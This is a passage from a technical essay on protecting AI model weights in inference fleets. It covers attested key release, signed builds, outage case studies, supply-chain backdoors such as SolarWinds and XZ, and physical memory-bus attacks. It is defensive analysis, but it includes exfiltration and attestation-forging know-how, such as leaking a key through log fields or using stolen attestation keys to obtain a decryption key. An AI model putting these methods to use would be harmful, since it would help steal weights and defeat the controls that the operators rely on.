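Attested key release also lets engineers have a full shell without access to the weights. The model owner's operators restart the faulty server into a debug image with a shell and the usual tools. The key service doesn't release the key to this image, just as it didn't for the engineer who added an SSH server to hers. A thief with an operator's account could take servers out of service this way, and perhaps use one to attack other machines, but couldn't read the weights there.

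Restarting a server into a debug image protects the weights only if the restart clears them from memory, including the accelerators' memory, and the key policy excludes the debug image's measurements. Engineers may be tempted to add those measurements when they are struggling with a fault that appears only with the real model loaded.

### One server that hangs under load

Suppose a server in a laboratory's inference fleet passes every test but sometimes hangs when it is busy with real requests. The monitoring system detects the hang and drains the server, which means the load balancer stops sending it new requests. Users whose requests were on it see an error and try again. Draining also removes the load that caused the hang, so if the server recovers, the operators can no longer observe the fault.

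If the server stays stuck, its memory contains the best evidence of the cause. A common kind of hang occurs when two threads, which are sequences of instructions that a program runs at the same time, each wait for the other to finish. On an ordinary server, an engineer could attach a debugger and might see this within minutes. Without a shell, the operators depend on approved commands. Somebody could write a command in advance to list which function each thread is running and what it is waiting for, without returning any data from memory. Without such a command, the operators have only the logs and metrics that left the server before it hung. If logging is as restricted as Apple's, these might amount to a few error codes and processing times.

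Next they restart the server. This may well fix the problem for now, but it destroys the record of which thread was waiting for which. A crash report on the disk may not survive either. On Apple's nodes, for example, each full restart makes the data volume's old contents unreadable, so any diagnostic data has to leave the node first.

When the server hangs again a day later, the operators replace it. If the new machine works under the same load, the old one probably has faulty hardware, and technicians can test it without any weights on it. If the new machine hangs too, the software is the more likely cause. The operators can learn this without logging in, but they need a record of which machine hung and when. Automatic replacement can lose that record if it returns the old machine to the pool too quickly.

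Finally, the operators try to reproduce the hang on separate machines where they can use a debugger. They can run the same software, but they no longer have the exact mix and timing of requests that caused the hang, and privacy rules may prevent them from saving users' prompts for debugging. They also shouldn't use the real weights. Random weights of the same shape will often do, since the program performs mostly the same operations whatever the values are. They work less well for a model that uses only some of its parameters at a time, because the weights help determine which parameters it uses, so random ones would spread the work differently across the hardware.

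Reproducing the hang can also be very slow. Suppose it occurs on average once in every 10,000 hours of server operation. A fleet of 5,000 servers would have one every two hours, so an engineer with a shell could study a new case within hours. A test pool of 20 servers would have one every 500 hours, or about every three weeks, even if it imitated the real load perfectly.

However, a fault this rare does little harm. If each hang takes a server out of service for half an hour, the fleet loses a quarter of one server's capacity on average, or 0.005% of its total capacity. A fault a hundred times more frequent would take away 0.5%, but the test pool would reproduce it about every five hours. Engineers can therefore study many of the faults that most need fixing without touching production. The main exception is a fault that depends on the size of the fleet, which no small test pool will reproduce.

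### Whether large outages require a shell

OpenAI had a fault of this kind on 11 December 2024. According to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024), all of the company's services failed or worked badly for more than four hours after it rolled out new monitoring software. The software made every machine send resource-intensive requests to the Kubernetes control plane. In a passage Willison (2024) quotes, OpenAI explains that each request used more resources in a larger cluster, and that requests from thousands of machines together overwhelmed the servers that receive them. According to a Best of AI summary, such faults often appear only in production, after the software has passed functional tests.

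OpenAI's engineers knew what to remove but couldn't reach the overloaded control plane to remove it. They regained access by shrinking the clusters, blocking network access to the administrative interfaces and adding capacity to the control plane. None of these steps requires a shell on the machines that run the models. OpenAI afterwards promised break-glass mechanisms so that its engineers could always reach the control plane.

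An emergency route through the control plane can still give access to the weights, because the control plane can start programs on the machines it manages. Bottlerocket's recovery instructions rely on this ability. A safer emergency route would accept only a few commands, such as removing a faulty program or reducing the number of machines, and the inference servers would run only programs in the approved image.

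AWS had a longer outage in its us-east-1 region, in Northern Virginia, on 19 and 20 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces it to DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. One copy of a program that updates DynamoDB's DNS records was running very late and replaced a new set of records with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old set as out of date, which left the service with no address. The automation couldn't repair this, so operators had to restore the records by hand.

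The failure spread to the system that manages EC2's physical hosts. This manager uses DynamoDB to regularly check each host and renew its lease. By the time DynamoDB recovered, many leases had expired, and the manager had so many to renew that its attempts timed out and went back in the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. After trying several other measures, engineers limited the incoming work and restarted some of the manager's machines. That cleared the queues, and a little over an hour later every host in the region had a lease again.

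Customers' existing EC2 instances kept running throughout the outage. AWS describes recovery steps only in the control plane and other supporting services, and mentions no login to the hosts that held customers' instances. The outage is therefore good evidence that a cloud provider can recover from a very large failure without shells on those hosts.

AWS's engineers may still have logged in to the management machines, since improvising a repair is much easier with a shell. DynamoDB isn't among the examples AWS gives of services with zero operator access, and AWS says its staff sometimes troubleshoot other internal systems under extra controls. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter on the software industry, notes that AWS's summary doesn't explain why the recovery took so long. More access might have shortened it, but access to the customers' hosts probably wouldn't have helped, because nothing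 was broken there.

Facebook's outage of October 2021 began during routine maintenance, according to the company's explanation quoted by Data Center Dynamics. Someone ran a command to measure the capacity of the backbone, the network that links Facebook's data centres, and it disconnected all of them. Facebook had a tool that checked commands and should have blocked this one, but the tool had a bug. Replacing a shell with software-checked commands can prevent many errors, but an error in the checks can still take down everything at once.

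An emergency route is useful only if it doesn't depend on the systems it is there to repair. During Facebook's outage, a shell on every server would not have helped, because engineers couldn't reach the servers over the network. Facebook's emergency network was also down. *How to Not Cut Off The Branch You're Sitting On*, a commentary on the outage, suggests that this network was probably inside the data centres that the failure had isolated, and would have been hard to use anyway. AWS had a milder version of this problem in 2025, when its engineers had to repair some of their internal tools before they could continue.

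Facebook's engineers most needed a way to restore the network between the data centres. Network equipment holds no model weights, so a company could keep emergency logins there and still have none on its inference servers. It would need to control these logins strictly, because someone who can reconfigure a router may be able to remove a limit on outgoing traffic that would slow the theft of the weights.

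### Why an inference server is easier to give up

There is a serious case for keeping some emergency route. Google says its staff kept using SSH for so long because it was useful for debugging and for teaching engineers how the systems work, and because the higher-level tools might not be available in an unforeseen disaster. Beekley (2022), in *How Google SREs Modify Production Resources Securely & Safely*, adds that automation is usually fast and secure but can't deal with every case, especially during an incident. When AWS's host manager was overloaded, for example, nobody had written a recovery procedure for it.

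The case for emergency logins is strongest when a machine holds irreplaceable data. If a failing database server has the only copy of a shop's latest orders, an engineer may have to log in to rescue them. An inference server normally holds no unique state, because the weights and software are stored elsewhere and a user can resend a lost prompt. The laboratory can therefore wipe the server without losing any lasting data, though it loses some capacity and the evidence about the fault.

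That argument holds only if a replacement machine can start. During the AWS outage, Redshift, the company's data-warehouse service, automatically began replacing machines whose credentials had expired, but EC2 couldn't launch new ones, so the affected clusters got stuck partway through the change. AWS's operators restored the last of them at 4:05 on the morning of 21 October, almost 14 hours after the main disruption had ended.

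An inference fleet with attested key release could fail in the same way. A restarted server must fetch the encrypted weights from the storage service and the key from the key service. If either service is down, a working server that restarts can no longer answer requests. A laboratory should therefore test a restart on one server before restarting many, and stop automatic replacement when new servers fail to load the model. It would also be sensible to keep an emergency route to the key service that lets staff restart it or add capacity but not change the key policy or export a key.

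Some companies already run emergency commands without giving anyone a session. At the software company Glean, an engineer submits a command through an internal portal, a colleague approves it, and an isolated service runs it with limited privileges. Glean designed the service to work even when an outage has damaged the normal access routes. A laboratory could use a similar service for the systems around its inference servers, and a debug image for the servers themselves. Its engineers could no longer examine a stuck server with the real weights in memory, and a few faults would take weeks longer to explain. That seems acceptable when a state might try to steal the weights.

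If the fault is in the approved software, replacing servers won't help, because every new one starts with the same bug. The laboratory has to return to an earlier image or quickly release a corrected one. Somebody must then decide under pressure which software may receive the key.

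## Signed software images and the build pipeline

A laboratory can remove every shell from its inference servers, but its engineers still write the software that runs on them. If the servers accept only signed software, anyone who can get a change signed can do whatever a shell would have allowed, on every server that installs the release.

Such a change can be only a few lines long. Suppose an engineer at the laboratory has a copy of the encrypted weights and wants the key. She adds code to the inference software that writes the 32-byte decryption key into the error-code field of an approved log. If the field holds eight bytes, four log entries are enough for the key. The servers still have no shell, and they pass attestation because the laboratory approved the release.

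### The path of one change

Her change first has to enter the source repository, the shared store of the company's code. The usual control is two-person review, in which somebody other than the author must approve each change. The approval has to cover the final version, or she could get a harmless draft approved and add her lines afterwards. The repository's administrators may not need a reviewer. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), an industry specification for protecting software from tampering, warns that these administrators can change code while bypassing a project's own controls.

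Next, a build server turns the approved source code into a program. Anyone who controls that server can add code that no reviewer saw. This is harder if each build runs in an isolated environment that employees can't enter and other builds can't affect. The build system can also sign a provenance record, which lists the source code, outside components and settings used to build the program. But an attacker who takes over the build system may be able to sign a false record.

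Reproducible builds avoid relying on a single build system. Developers remove anything that varies from one build to the next, such as timestamps, so that the same source code always produces the same file. A second team can then build the release on separate machines and compare the hashes. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) describes monitors that do this for every package that changes and raise an alarm if the hashes differ. To go unnoticed, an attacker would have to make the same change on both build systems. The comparison doesn't catch malicious source code that an engineer got past a reviewer, since both teams would build it.

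The finished image then needs a signature. A company can keep its signing key in a hardware security module, a device that signs files without revealing the key. A thief can't copy the key, but the device will sign a malicious image if the pipeline submits one. The company therefore has to control who can submit images as strictly as it controls the key.

Large companies usually install a new release in waves, starting with a few servers. This does much more to prevent outages than to protect weights. If the first wave covers 1% of a fleet of 5,000 servers, 50 servers run the engineer's change, and she needs only one of them to get the weights. Running the first wave on test servers with stand-in weights and a throwaway key would be safer.

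Finally, the server checks the image's signature when it starts, or a key service compares its measurements with the approved values. Old releases with known flaws are a problem here too, because their signatures remain valid. A server can reject them by keeping the lowest version number it will accept in a hardware counter that only goes up. Engineers sometimes need to return to the previous version, so the company shouldn't raise the number until the new release has proved reliable. If the new release fixes a serious security flaw, the company may have to raise the number sooner.

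### How AWS and Google control releases

AWS uses several of these controls for the Nitro System. According to AWS's *Change management for the Nitro System*, every change must be reviewed by at least one other team member or stakeholder and by a "Bar Raiser", an engineer with long experience of EC2. AWS's independent security team and EC2's engineers also review significant changes. The code must then pass automated checks that nobody can bypass. Only the automated pipeline can use the signing key, and it logs every use. A separate system installs the release in waves across AWS's regions and automatically reverses it if servers behave abnormally.

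A developer who wrote a malicious Nitro change would therefore have to deceive or recruit at least two colleagues. NCC Group's design review also found no way for a Nitro developer to slip in unauthorised functions. AWS's account doesn't mention independent rebuilds or a public record of releases, so customers have to trust AWS to follow its own process.

Google's equivalent is Binary Authorization for Borg. Borg, the system that runs programs on Google's servers, launches more than four billion containers a week, according to *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025). Google's first publication on the scheme (Google, 2019) presented it as protection against both dishonest employees and outsiders who had stolen an employee's account.

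Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* explains that each service has a policy on what may run under its name. By default, the code must come from Google's repository, where another engineer has normally reviewed it, and Google must be able to trace the program back to that code. Even if the employee who starts a program has permission to run it, Borg's central controller checks the policy before giving the program a certificate. The program needs this certificate to identify itself to databases and other services. The scheme resembles attested key release, with a certificate in place of the decryption key. At least once a day, Google also checks programs that are already running and tells a service's owners about any that break the policy.

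The scheme has two gaps that would matter to an AI laboratory. Google imports open-source code, and it often lacks the same controls over each change outside developers make to that code. Google also says that human review before deployment doesn't suit some work, including iterative development of machine-learning code. It uses other controls for such work. A laboratory that made the same exception should keep the exempt code off any server that can decrypt valuable weights.

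A laboratory that runs its fleet on Kubernetes would have to add a similar check. The payments company Block points out that Kubernetes will run any image it is given, whatever its source. Block built its own plug-in to check each image's signatures and provenance before it runs.

Google put the main ideas of its scheme into SLSA, which other companies can use to describe how well they protect their software. SLSA's *Build* sets out levels for the build system, and SLSA's *Source* does the same for the repository:

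| Level | Main requirement | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Build 1 | A provenance record for each program | Catches mistakes, but an attacker can easily forge the record |
| Build 2 | A hosted build system that signs the record | Protects against tampering after the build |
| Build 3 | Strict separation between builds, with signing secrets out of their reach | Protects against tampering during the build |
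| Source 1 | A version control system | Identifies each version of the code |
| Source 2 | A complete, permanent history | Shows who changed what, and when |
| Source 3 | Continuous enforcement of the company's own rules | Gives evidence that the rules applied to every change |
| Source 4 | Review of every change by two trusted people | Makes it harder for one insider to add malicious code |

SLSA (2025) added the source levels in version 1.2, released in November 2025, and is still developing tracks for build environments and for dependencies (the outside components that a program uses). Software at the highest level of both current tracks could still contain the engineer's lines if her reviewer missed them. SLSA doesn't assess code quality, and it can't protect customers from a company that deliberately releases malicious software.

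### Two attacks on real pipelines

In 2020, attackers used SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, to deliver a backdoor to its customers. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes the program they had installed on one of the company's build servers. Every second, it checked whether the server was building SolarWinds' Orion product. If so, it replaced one source file with a version containing the backdoor, waited for the build to finish and put the original back. It also checked that the new file matched the expected one, since a failed build would have made the developers investigate.

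SolarWinds then signed the backdoored software and sent it out through its normal updates, according to Krebs on Security (2021). The updates went to as many as 18,000 customers (Vumetric, 2021), although SecurityWeek reports that the attackers followed up on only a few hundred.

Source review could not have caught this substitution, and the signature made the backdoor look legitimate. A reproducible build would very probably have caught it, because a clean second machine would have produced a different file from the same source code. Isolation would also have made the attack harder. The attackers' program stayed on the build server and started again after each restart, which would have been hard on a server that began each build from a fresh image. SLSA's planned build-environment track is meant to help detect tampering with the core components of such a server.

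The attack on XZ Utils, a set of compression tools used on many Linux systems, didn't require a break-in. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) traces it to an account called Jia Tan, which began contributing useful code in 2021. Another account pressured the project's unpaid maintainer, and by December 2022 Jia Tan was approving changes alone. Jia Tan also got Google's automated testing service to stop testing a feature that the backdoor would later need.

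In February 2024, Jia Tan added the backdoor to the repository inside two compressed files that looked like test data. The script that activated it was only in the release archives, the source code packages that Linux distributions build from. On affected systems, the SSH server loaded the XZ code, so an attacker with the right private key could run commands as root without logging in.

Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, describes discovering the backdoor after he noticed that SSH logins were using a lot of processor time. In his test, a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. The backdoored versions had mostly reached only pre-release editions of Linux. In effect, a staged rollout exposed the attack, though with a lot of luck.

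The most reliable control would have been to build directly from the repository, which lacked the activating script, or at least to compare the release archive with it. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) proposes using a sandbox to isolate the phases of a build from each other, which would also have kept the backdoor out of the library. A reproducible build from the release archive would not have helped, since every machine would have produced the same backdoored library. Signatures did not help either because, as Liguori (2024) pointed out, the attacker clearly had access to the project's signing key. A second reviewer might have asked what the test files were for, but could not have read their compressed contents.

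An inference server without SSH would have been safe from this backdoor. But an attacker could use the same method on a library that the inference software loads, and the backdoor would then be part of the approved image.

### What a transparency log adds

A transparency log can stop a company from releasing malicious software secretly, though the company could still release it openly. Nobody can remove an entry unnoticed, because the log's latest state depends on all the earlier ones. The log becomes a control when access to something important requires an entry in it. For example, a user's phone sends data to Apple's servers only if their software is in the log. To protect weights, a key service could release the key only to software in the log.

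Suppose the engineer persuades the people who approve releases to sign a special image for one server. Without a log, the engineer could start the server, take the key and delete the image within an hour. A log would require them to record the image first, in an entry they couldn't remove. That would probably deter some insiders. Lins and colleagues add that a log can expose a stolen signing key, because its real owner may see a release they never made.

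Apple publishes its server software as well as the log, but a laboratory may not want competitors to see how it serves its models. It could publish only the hashes and give auditors confidential access to the source code and build instructions. The auditors would rebuild each release and check that its hash matched the published one. Competitors would learn very little beyond how often the laboratory released software. SLSA already has a suitable format for the auditors' findings, a signed summary stating that a particular version of the code met a given level.

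This arrangement would suit weights better than users' data. Users have to trust auditors they didn't choose, whereas a laboratory that wants to protect its weights from its own staff can choose auditors it trusts. The hashes should still be public, because otherwise dishonest insiders could show the auditors one log and the key service another. The main drawback is that fewer people would look for flaws. Sentry Security found the darwin-init flaw because Apple had opened its software to outsiders. The auditors' copies of the code would also be a target for thieves.

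AI could help auditors keep up with frequent releases. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5 could summarise the differences between two compiled versions of the XZ library and judge whether the new one was malicious. GPT-5 correctly flagged the backdoor. The smaller GPT-5 mini missed it when working from its own summaries but caught it when given GPT-5's. The XZ backdoor is famous and the models may have seen it in training, so the result is weaker evidence that they would catch an unknown one.

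### Settings and model files

A pipeline that checks only programs leaves servers open to attack through their configuration. An approved program may behave safely with one setting and write its memory to a file with another. Changing the address that receives a server's logs could send them to an attacker. Google therefore requires the same review for configuration as for code, even when staff want to change a single command-line option on a protected service. The darwin-init flaw on Apple's servers was also a gap in checking configuration.

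Model files need the same care as software images, because researchers have often saved models in Python's pickle format, which can contain instructions that run when a program loads the file. A person who can replace such a file can run code on the inference server without changing the software image. The XZ backdoor was similarly hidden in test files, which nobody would normally expect to end up as running code. A laboratory should use a format that holds only numbers and descriptions of them, and have the server check the file's hash or signature before loading it. The software that reads the file can still have bugs, which a malformed file might exploit.

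### Emergency releases

Google lets developers bypass its deployment check in an emergency, when they may need to run code that nobody has reviewed. The developer has to give a reason, and Google's system logs the details, keeps a snapshot of the code, and alerts the central security team and the team that owns the service.

That is a sensible compromise for many services, but it relies mainly on detection, which may come too late to stop an 84-second copy of the weights. A laboratory can use the emergency route for the systems around its inference servers but have the key service reject unreviewed images. Returning to the previous release needs no new review, but if that release has the same fault, the laboratory has to accept an outage until two people have reviewed a correction. The review can be quick if the correction is only a few lines long.

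### Two-person review when AI writes the code

The two-reviewer requirement has become harder to meet as AI writes more code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says that lines of code almost certainly overstate the real gain. The 80% figure covers the whole codebase, so it doesn't show how much of the software that handles readable weights comes from Claude.

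Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* calls code review a bottleneck and describes an AI reviewer that the company uses on nearly every proposed change. The share of changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. A person still decides whether to approve each change.

The best evidence of what can happen elsewhere comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), which studies a company that told its staff to double their output with AI. The share of proposed changes with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Changes per developer also grew about 1.8-fold. If these figures apply to the same period, the number of changes with no human review rose roughly fivefold, from 11 in every 100 to about 58 in the 180 that replaced them.

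The company's code didn't obviously get worse. Developers reversed more changes than before, but reversals grew more slowly than the total number of changes. However, developers reverse changes that cause visible problems, so the number of reversals wouldn't reveal a well-hidden backdoor. Some companies have gone further. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the instructions that StrongDM, a seller of access-control software, gives its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

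SLSA's highest source level ordinarily requires two "trusted persons", defined as humans, to agree to each change, so a company that leaves approval to AI agents couldn't reach it that way. SLSA does allow a standing exception for a "trusted robot", provided that no one person can influence the robot's identity or code. An AI coding agent fits this exception poorly, because whoever writes its instructions influences what it produces. Even when two people do approve each change, the rule may provide less assurance than it used to, because an engineer can submit code that Claude wrote and a colleague can approve it after a skim, without either of them reading it properly.

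An AI reviewer is useful but doesn't fully replace the second person. If two independent reviewers each miss a certain kind of backdoor half the time, both will miss it a quarter of the time. If the same model writes and reviews the code, both checks may miss the same backdoor, and an attacker can privately test versions of a backdoor against the model until one gets through. An AI agent that can approve its own changes also counts as an operator here, since it is software acting for a person.

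The best answer is probably to minimize the amount of software that can read the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommended a loader that rarely changes. A laboratory could have two people read every line of it, whether a person or an AI wrote it, and let AI write and review most of the other code. The programs that run the model's arithmetic on the accelerators also work on readable weights, but they are harder to handle this way because laboratories change them often to make their models faster and cheaper to run.

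## Physical access to the servers

Removing remote logins from a server doesn't prevent physical access to it. Factory workers assemble it, shippers deliver it, and data-centre technicians open it to replace failed parts, some of which may go on to a repair depot. An intruder who gets into the building can reach it too. None of these people needs a shell to get at the hardware, and careful review of the software doesn't stop them.

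NCC Group left physical security out of its review of the Nitro System. NVIDIA lists physical attacks among the threats that a confidential virtual machine doesn't protect against.

### From a stolen disk to a tapped memory bus

Most designs use disk encryption, secure boot and memory encryption, which help against different attacks:

| Attack | Disk encryption | Secure boot | Memory encryption |
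|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing a disk | Protects the weights unless the thief also gets the key | No help | No help |
| Attaching a device to a running server | No help once the weights are in memory | Can refuse to start software from the device, but can't stop it from reading memory | Helps only if the processor also blocks the device's requests |
| Altering the hardware before delivery | No help once the weights are in memory | Catches altered firmware, but not an altered or added chip | Limits what an altered memory module could reveal, but not an altered processor |
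| Reading the memory bus, the wires between processor and memory | No help | No help | Hides the data from simple reading, but researchers got around it in 2025 |

Theft of a disk is the easiest physical attack to defend against. On a Nitro host, the disk keys are readable only in the memory of the Nitro Cards, so a thief who takes just the disk gets ciphertext. Apple doesn't promise to keep model files secret, so someone who stole a disk from one of its nodes might be able to read the weights.

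Attached devices are more dangerous because expansion cards can often read a server's memory directly. Intel's processors encrypt data on its way to external memory but keep it readable inside the chip (Intel, 2026). A card's request passes through the chip, so memory encryption alone wouldn't stop it. TDX, Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines, adds a separate check. If anything outside the protected area tries to read a virtual machine's private memory, the processor returns a fixed pattern instead of the data.

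Tampering in the supply chain can defeat the checks. If someone swapped the root-of-trust chip before delivery, the replacement's measurements would be worthless, and the laboratory could detect the swap only by inspecting the hardware or checking it against an independent source.

Memory encryption works well against a thief who removes a memory module and analyses it elsewhere, but its guarantees are much weaker against a device on the bus of a running server. According to *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025), Intel and AMD both explicitly exclude such devices from what their technologies protect against.

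### Three attacks on memory encryption

In autumn 2025, two research groups published three attacks of this kind. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory. SGX is Intel's older technology for isolating part of a program, and TDX still relies on it to sign attestations.

| Attack | Research groups | Cost of equipment | Systems affected | What the researchers obtained |
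|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven and Birmingham | Under €50 | DDR4 servers using Intel SGX or AMD SEV-SNP | Read and write access to memory that SGX protects |
| WireTap | Georgia Tech and Purdue | At most $1,000 | DDR4 servers using SGX | SGX attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech and Purdue | Under $1,000 | DDR5 servers using SGX, TDX or SEV-SNP | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from inside an AMD confidential virtual machine |

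The attack equipment was surprisingly cheap. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) write in *TEE.fail* that earlier work had put the price of such equipment at around $170,000, but they built theirs from second-hand parts and say that computer hobbyists could do the same. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) gives a range of $50 to $1,000 for the two DDR4 attacks.

The attacks affect most recent server processors. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists third-generation Xeon processors as targets of WireTap and Battering RAM, and fourth-generation, fifth-generation and Xeon 6 processors as targets of TEE.fail. Chuang and colleagues also succeeded against AMD's Zen 5 processors, which have a feature meant to prevent earlier software attacks on encrypted memory.

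All three attacks exploit the fact that server processors encrypt memory deterministically, which means the same data at the same address produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. Someone watching the bus can tell when a value repeats, and can sometimes work out what it is. Intel's earlier SGX processors for PCs avoided this by mixing in a value that changed with every write. But that design could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, and Intel wanted to protect up to a terabyte on servers.

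An attacker would probably struggle to read a model's weights by watching for repeats in the encrypted data. Intel says WireTap works on low-entropy data, which has few likely values. The encryption handles 16 bytes at a time, enough for sixteen 8-bit weights, which could in principle take 2¹²⁸ different combinations of values. TEE.fail's equipment also watched only one of the server's many memory channels. The researchers instead took keys, which are much easier targets because they are short. Battering RAM is more worrying for bulk copying because it gave direct access to protected memory, although only on older DDR4 machines.

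The attacks need different kinds of access. According to KU Leuven, Battering RAM needs only limited access to the motherboard, for instance through maintenance staff, and leaves no trace. Intel and AMD had added software protections after the same team's 2024 attack, BadRAM. But Battering RAM's interposer behaves normally at first and turns malicious only later, according to the researchers, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), so a check at start-up wouldn't catch it.

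TEE.fail also required control of the host's operating system. On a server without operator access, a technician would need a flaw in the host's software as well as an interposer. The lack of operator access would not hinder someone attacking their own server.

Chuang and colleagues also undermined GPU attestation. They passed NVIDIA's confidential-computing check while running programs with no hardware protection, by presenting a genuine attestation from a GPU in a different computer. They apparently didn't need to forge the GPU's signature. The link between the GPU and the machine supposedly containing it failed because it depended on Intel's attestation, which they could now forge.

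### The vendors' replies

Intel said that the two DDR4 attacks were outside the protection it had promised, citing a paper it published in 2021, and that it would not register them as vulnerabilities. It repeated this position after TEE.fail. AMD likewise says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

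Fifth-generation Xeon processors and some Xeon 6 models can store a short code with each piece of data in memory and use it to detect changes. Intel says this gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. The codes don't hide the ciphertext, so they probably won't stop an attacker who only watches the bus. They also take up space that the memory would otherwise use for error correction, which makes the server somewhat less reliable.

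A full fix seems to be years away. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't change the encryption of existing processors through an update. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) concludes that waiting for new hardware is not realistic.

The vendors are right that they had excluded these attacks in advance. But many customers buy confidential computing so that they don't have to trust whoever runs the server. Intel advises them to understand the physical protection of the machines they rely on, which in practice means trusting the data centre.

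### A thief with a server of their own

The worst consequence for weights may be that a thief could get the decryption key by attacking a server they own, rather than one in the laboratory's data centre. Suppose a laboratory's key service releases the decryption key to any machine with a valid Intel attestation and the approved measurements. A thief who has extracted an attestation key from their own server can sign a false statement that the server is running the approved image, and the key service will then send them the decryption key. The thief still needs the encrypted weights and a network route to the key service, but an insider or a separate break-in could provide both.

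Attestation fails here because it reports what a machine runs but not where it is. The key service could remedy this by keeping a list of the laboratory's own machines and refusing all others, as Chuang and colleagues suggest. Sakurai describes one way to do this. Each processor has a unique identifier, and the organisation that owns the machine signs a certificate containing it. The key service compares the identifier in the certificate with the one in the attestation. An attestation forged with a stolen key would still carry the identifier of the processor the key came from, so a server the thief bought elsewhere would fail the check. In Sakurai's tests, the comparison added about five milliseconds.

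Intel is working on a similar scheme. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) proposes a standard format for a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner. Rezabek and colleagues instead combine Intel's attestation with one from a security chip that the cloud provider has certified, so a thief would need to defeat both.

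These schemes still depend on physical security. Sakurai excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own machines from the threat model. Rezabek and colleagues assume that a cloud provider has too much to lose to attack its own servers, which is reasonable for the company but not for a bribed technician. A technician who extracted the attestation key from a listed machine could use it from anywhere until the laboratory removed that machine from the list. The laboratory should therefore remove a machine from the list before anyone repairs, sells or scraps it.

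Thieves may not always need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack on AMD's older Milan processors that extracts the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys.

### Guarding the hardware

At the factory, Apple inventories each server's components and photographs them at high resolution. It then seals the server and activates a tamper switch, which detects if someone opens the case. When the server reaches the data centre, Apple's teams check it again by comparing records from independent sources. They then issue its certificate while an outside observer watches.

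Such an inspection should reveal an added chip or interposer if it was there at the time. A change inside a chip is harder to spot because the package can look identical from outside. Factory photographs also can't show what a technician does to the server later. After the inspection, protection depends on the tamper switch, whoever controls access to the room, and whether Apple inspects a repaired node again before returning it to service.

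AWS relies on controlling who enters its data centres. Staff must say which layer of the building they need to reach, and AWS grants access only for a limited time. No storage media may leave a site until AWS has destroyed them or wiped them under NIST 800-88, a US government standard. That rule protects well against data leaking through disks sent for repair or resold. The time limit protects less against a technician whose legitimate work may involve opening the server and handling its memory modules. A laboratory could ask for two technicians from different teams at every open server.

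Apple's deployment on Google Cloud needed a different approach because Apple doesn't own the buildings and the servers use Intel processors with TDX, the technology that TEE.fail broke. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the service, so nobody can secretly add a machine. For components that an attacker could use to extract users' data, the software attestation must rest on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. An attacker with a forged Intel attestation would also need to defeat the other vendor's root of trust and get the machine into the ledger. When Apple announced the deployment in June 2026, it said these protections would arrive gradually during a summer preview.

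A key service could use a similar ledger to protect weights. The ledger would be most useful against machines from outside the fleet. It wouldn't help if someone attacked a listed machine without moving it.

### Why target diffusion doesn't protect weights

Apple assumes that some physical attacks will succeed. Its threat model includes an attacker with the skill to open a node and extract the data it is processing. To limit the damage, Apple designed the system so that nobody can steer a chosen person's requests to a chosen node, a property it calls target diffusion. An attacker would need to control both Apple's load balancer and the outside company's relay to identify users by their internet address. Auditors can also check statistically whether the load balancer favours some nodes.

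This works because an attacker who controls one node in a fleet of 5,000 gets only about 0.02% of the requests, from users they didn't choose. Even a user who sent 1,000 requests to random nodes would have only an 18% chance of reaching the compromised one at least once.

Users' requests are spread across many nodes, but every replica of a model contains the same weights. A thief with access to a single node that holds the whole model gets all of the weights, but only 0.02% of the requests.

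Adding servers makes the difference larger. Suppose that each server has an independent chance *p* of a successful physical attack in a given year, and that the fleet has *n* servers:

expected share of requests exposed at the year's end = *p*

chance that a thief gets the weights = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p*, the chance that a given server is compromised during the year, is 0.01% (a figure chosen only for illustration), a fleet of 500 servers has about a 5% chance of losing its weights that year, and a fleet of 5,000 has about a 39% chance. The expected share of exposed requests is 0.01% for both fleets. Apple can tolerate the occasional compromised node because it reveals few requests, but a laboratory can't tolerate even one because it would expose the weights.

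### Splitting a model across servers

A laboratory can avoid putting a complete copy of the weights on any one server. Very large models often need several machines anyway, each holding part of the weights. The machines that together hold one complete copy are called a serving group. A thief has to obtain every part to have the whole model.

Splitting a model among the GPUs inside one server doesn't force a thief to compromise more than one machine, since someone who opens the case can reach all the GPUs. NVIDIA supports a protected configuration of eight GPUs and four switching chips (NVIDIA, 2025). With 80 gigabytes of memory per GPU, it has 640 gigabytes in total, enough for many models. Mistral Large 4 takes up 1.05 terabytes in 8-bit form, so it would need at least two such servers, and a thief would have to compromise more than one machine.

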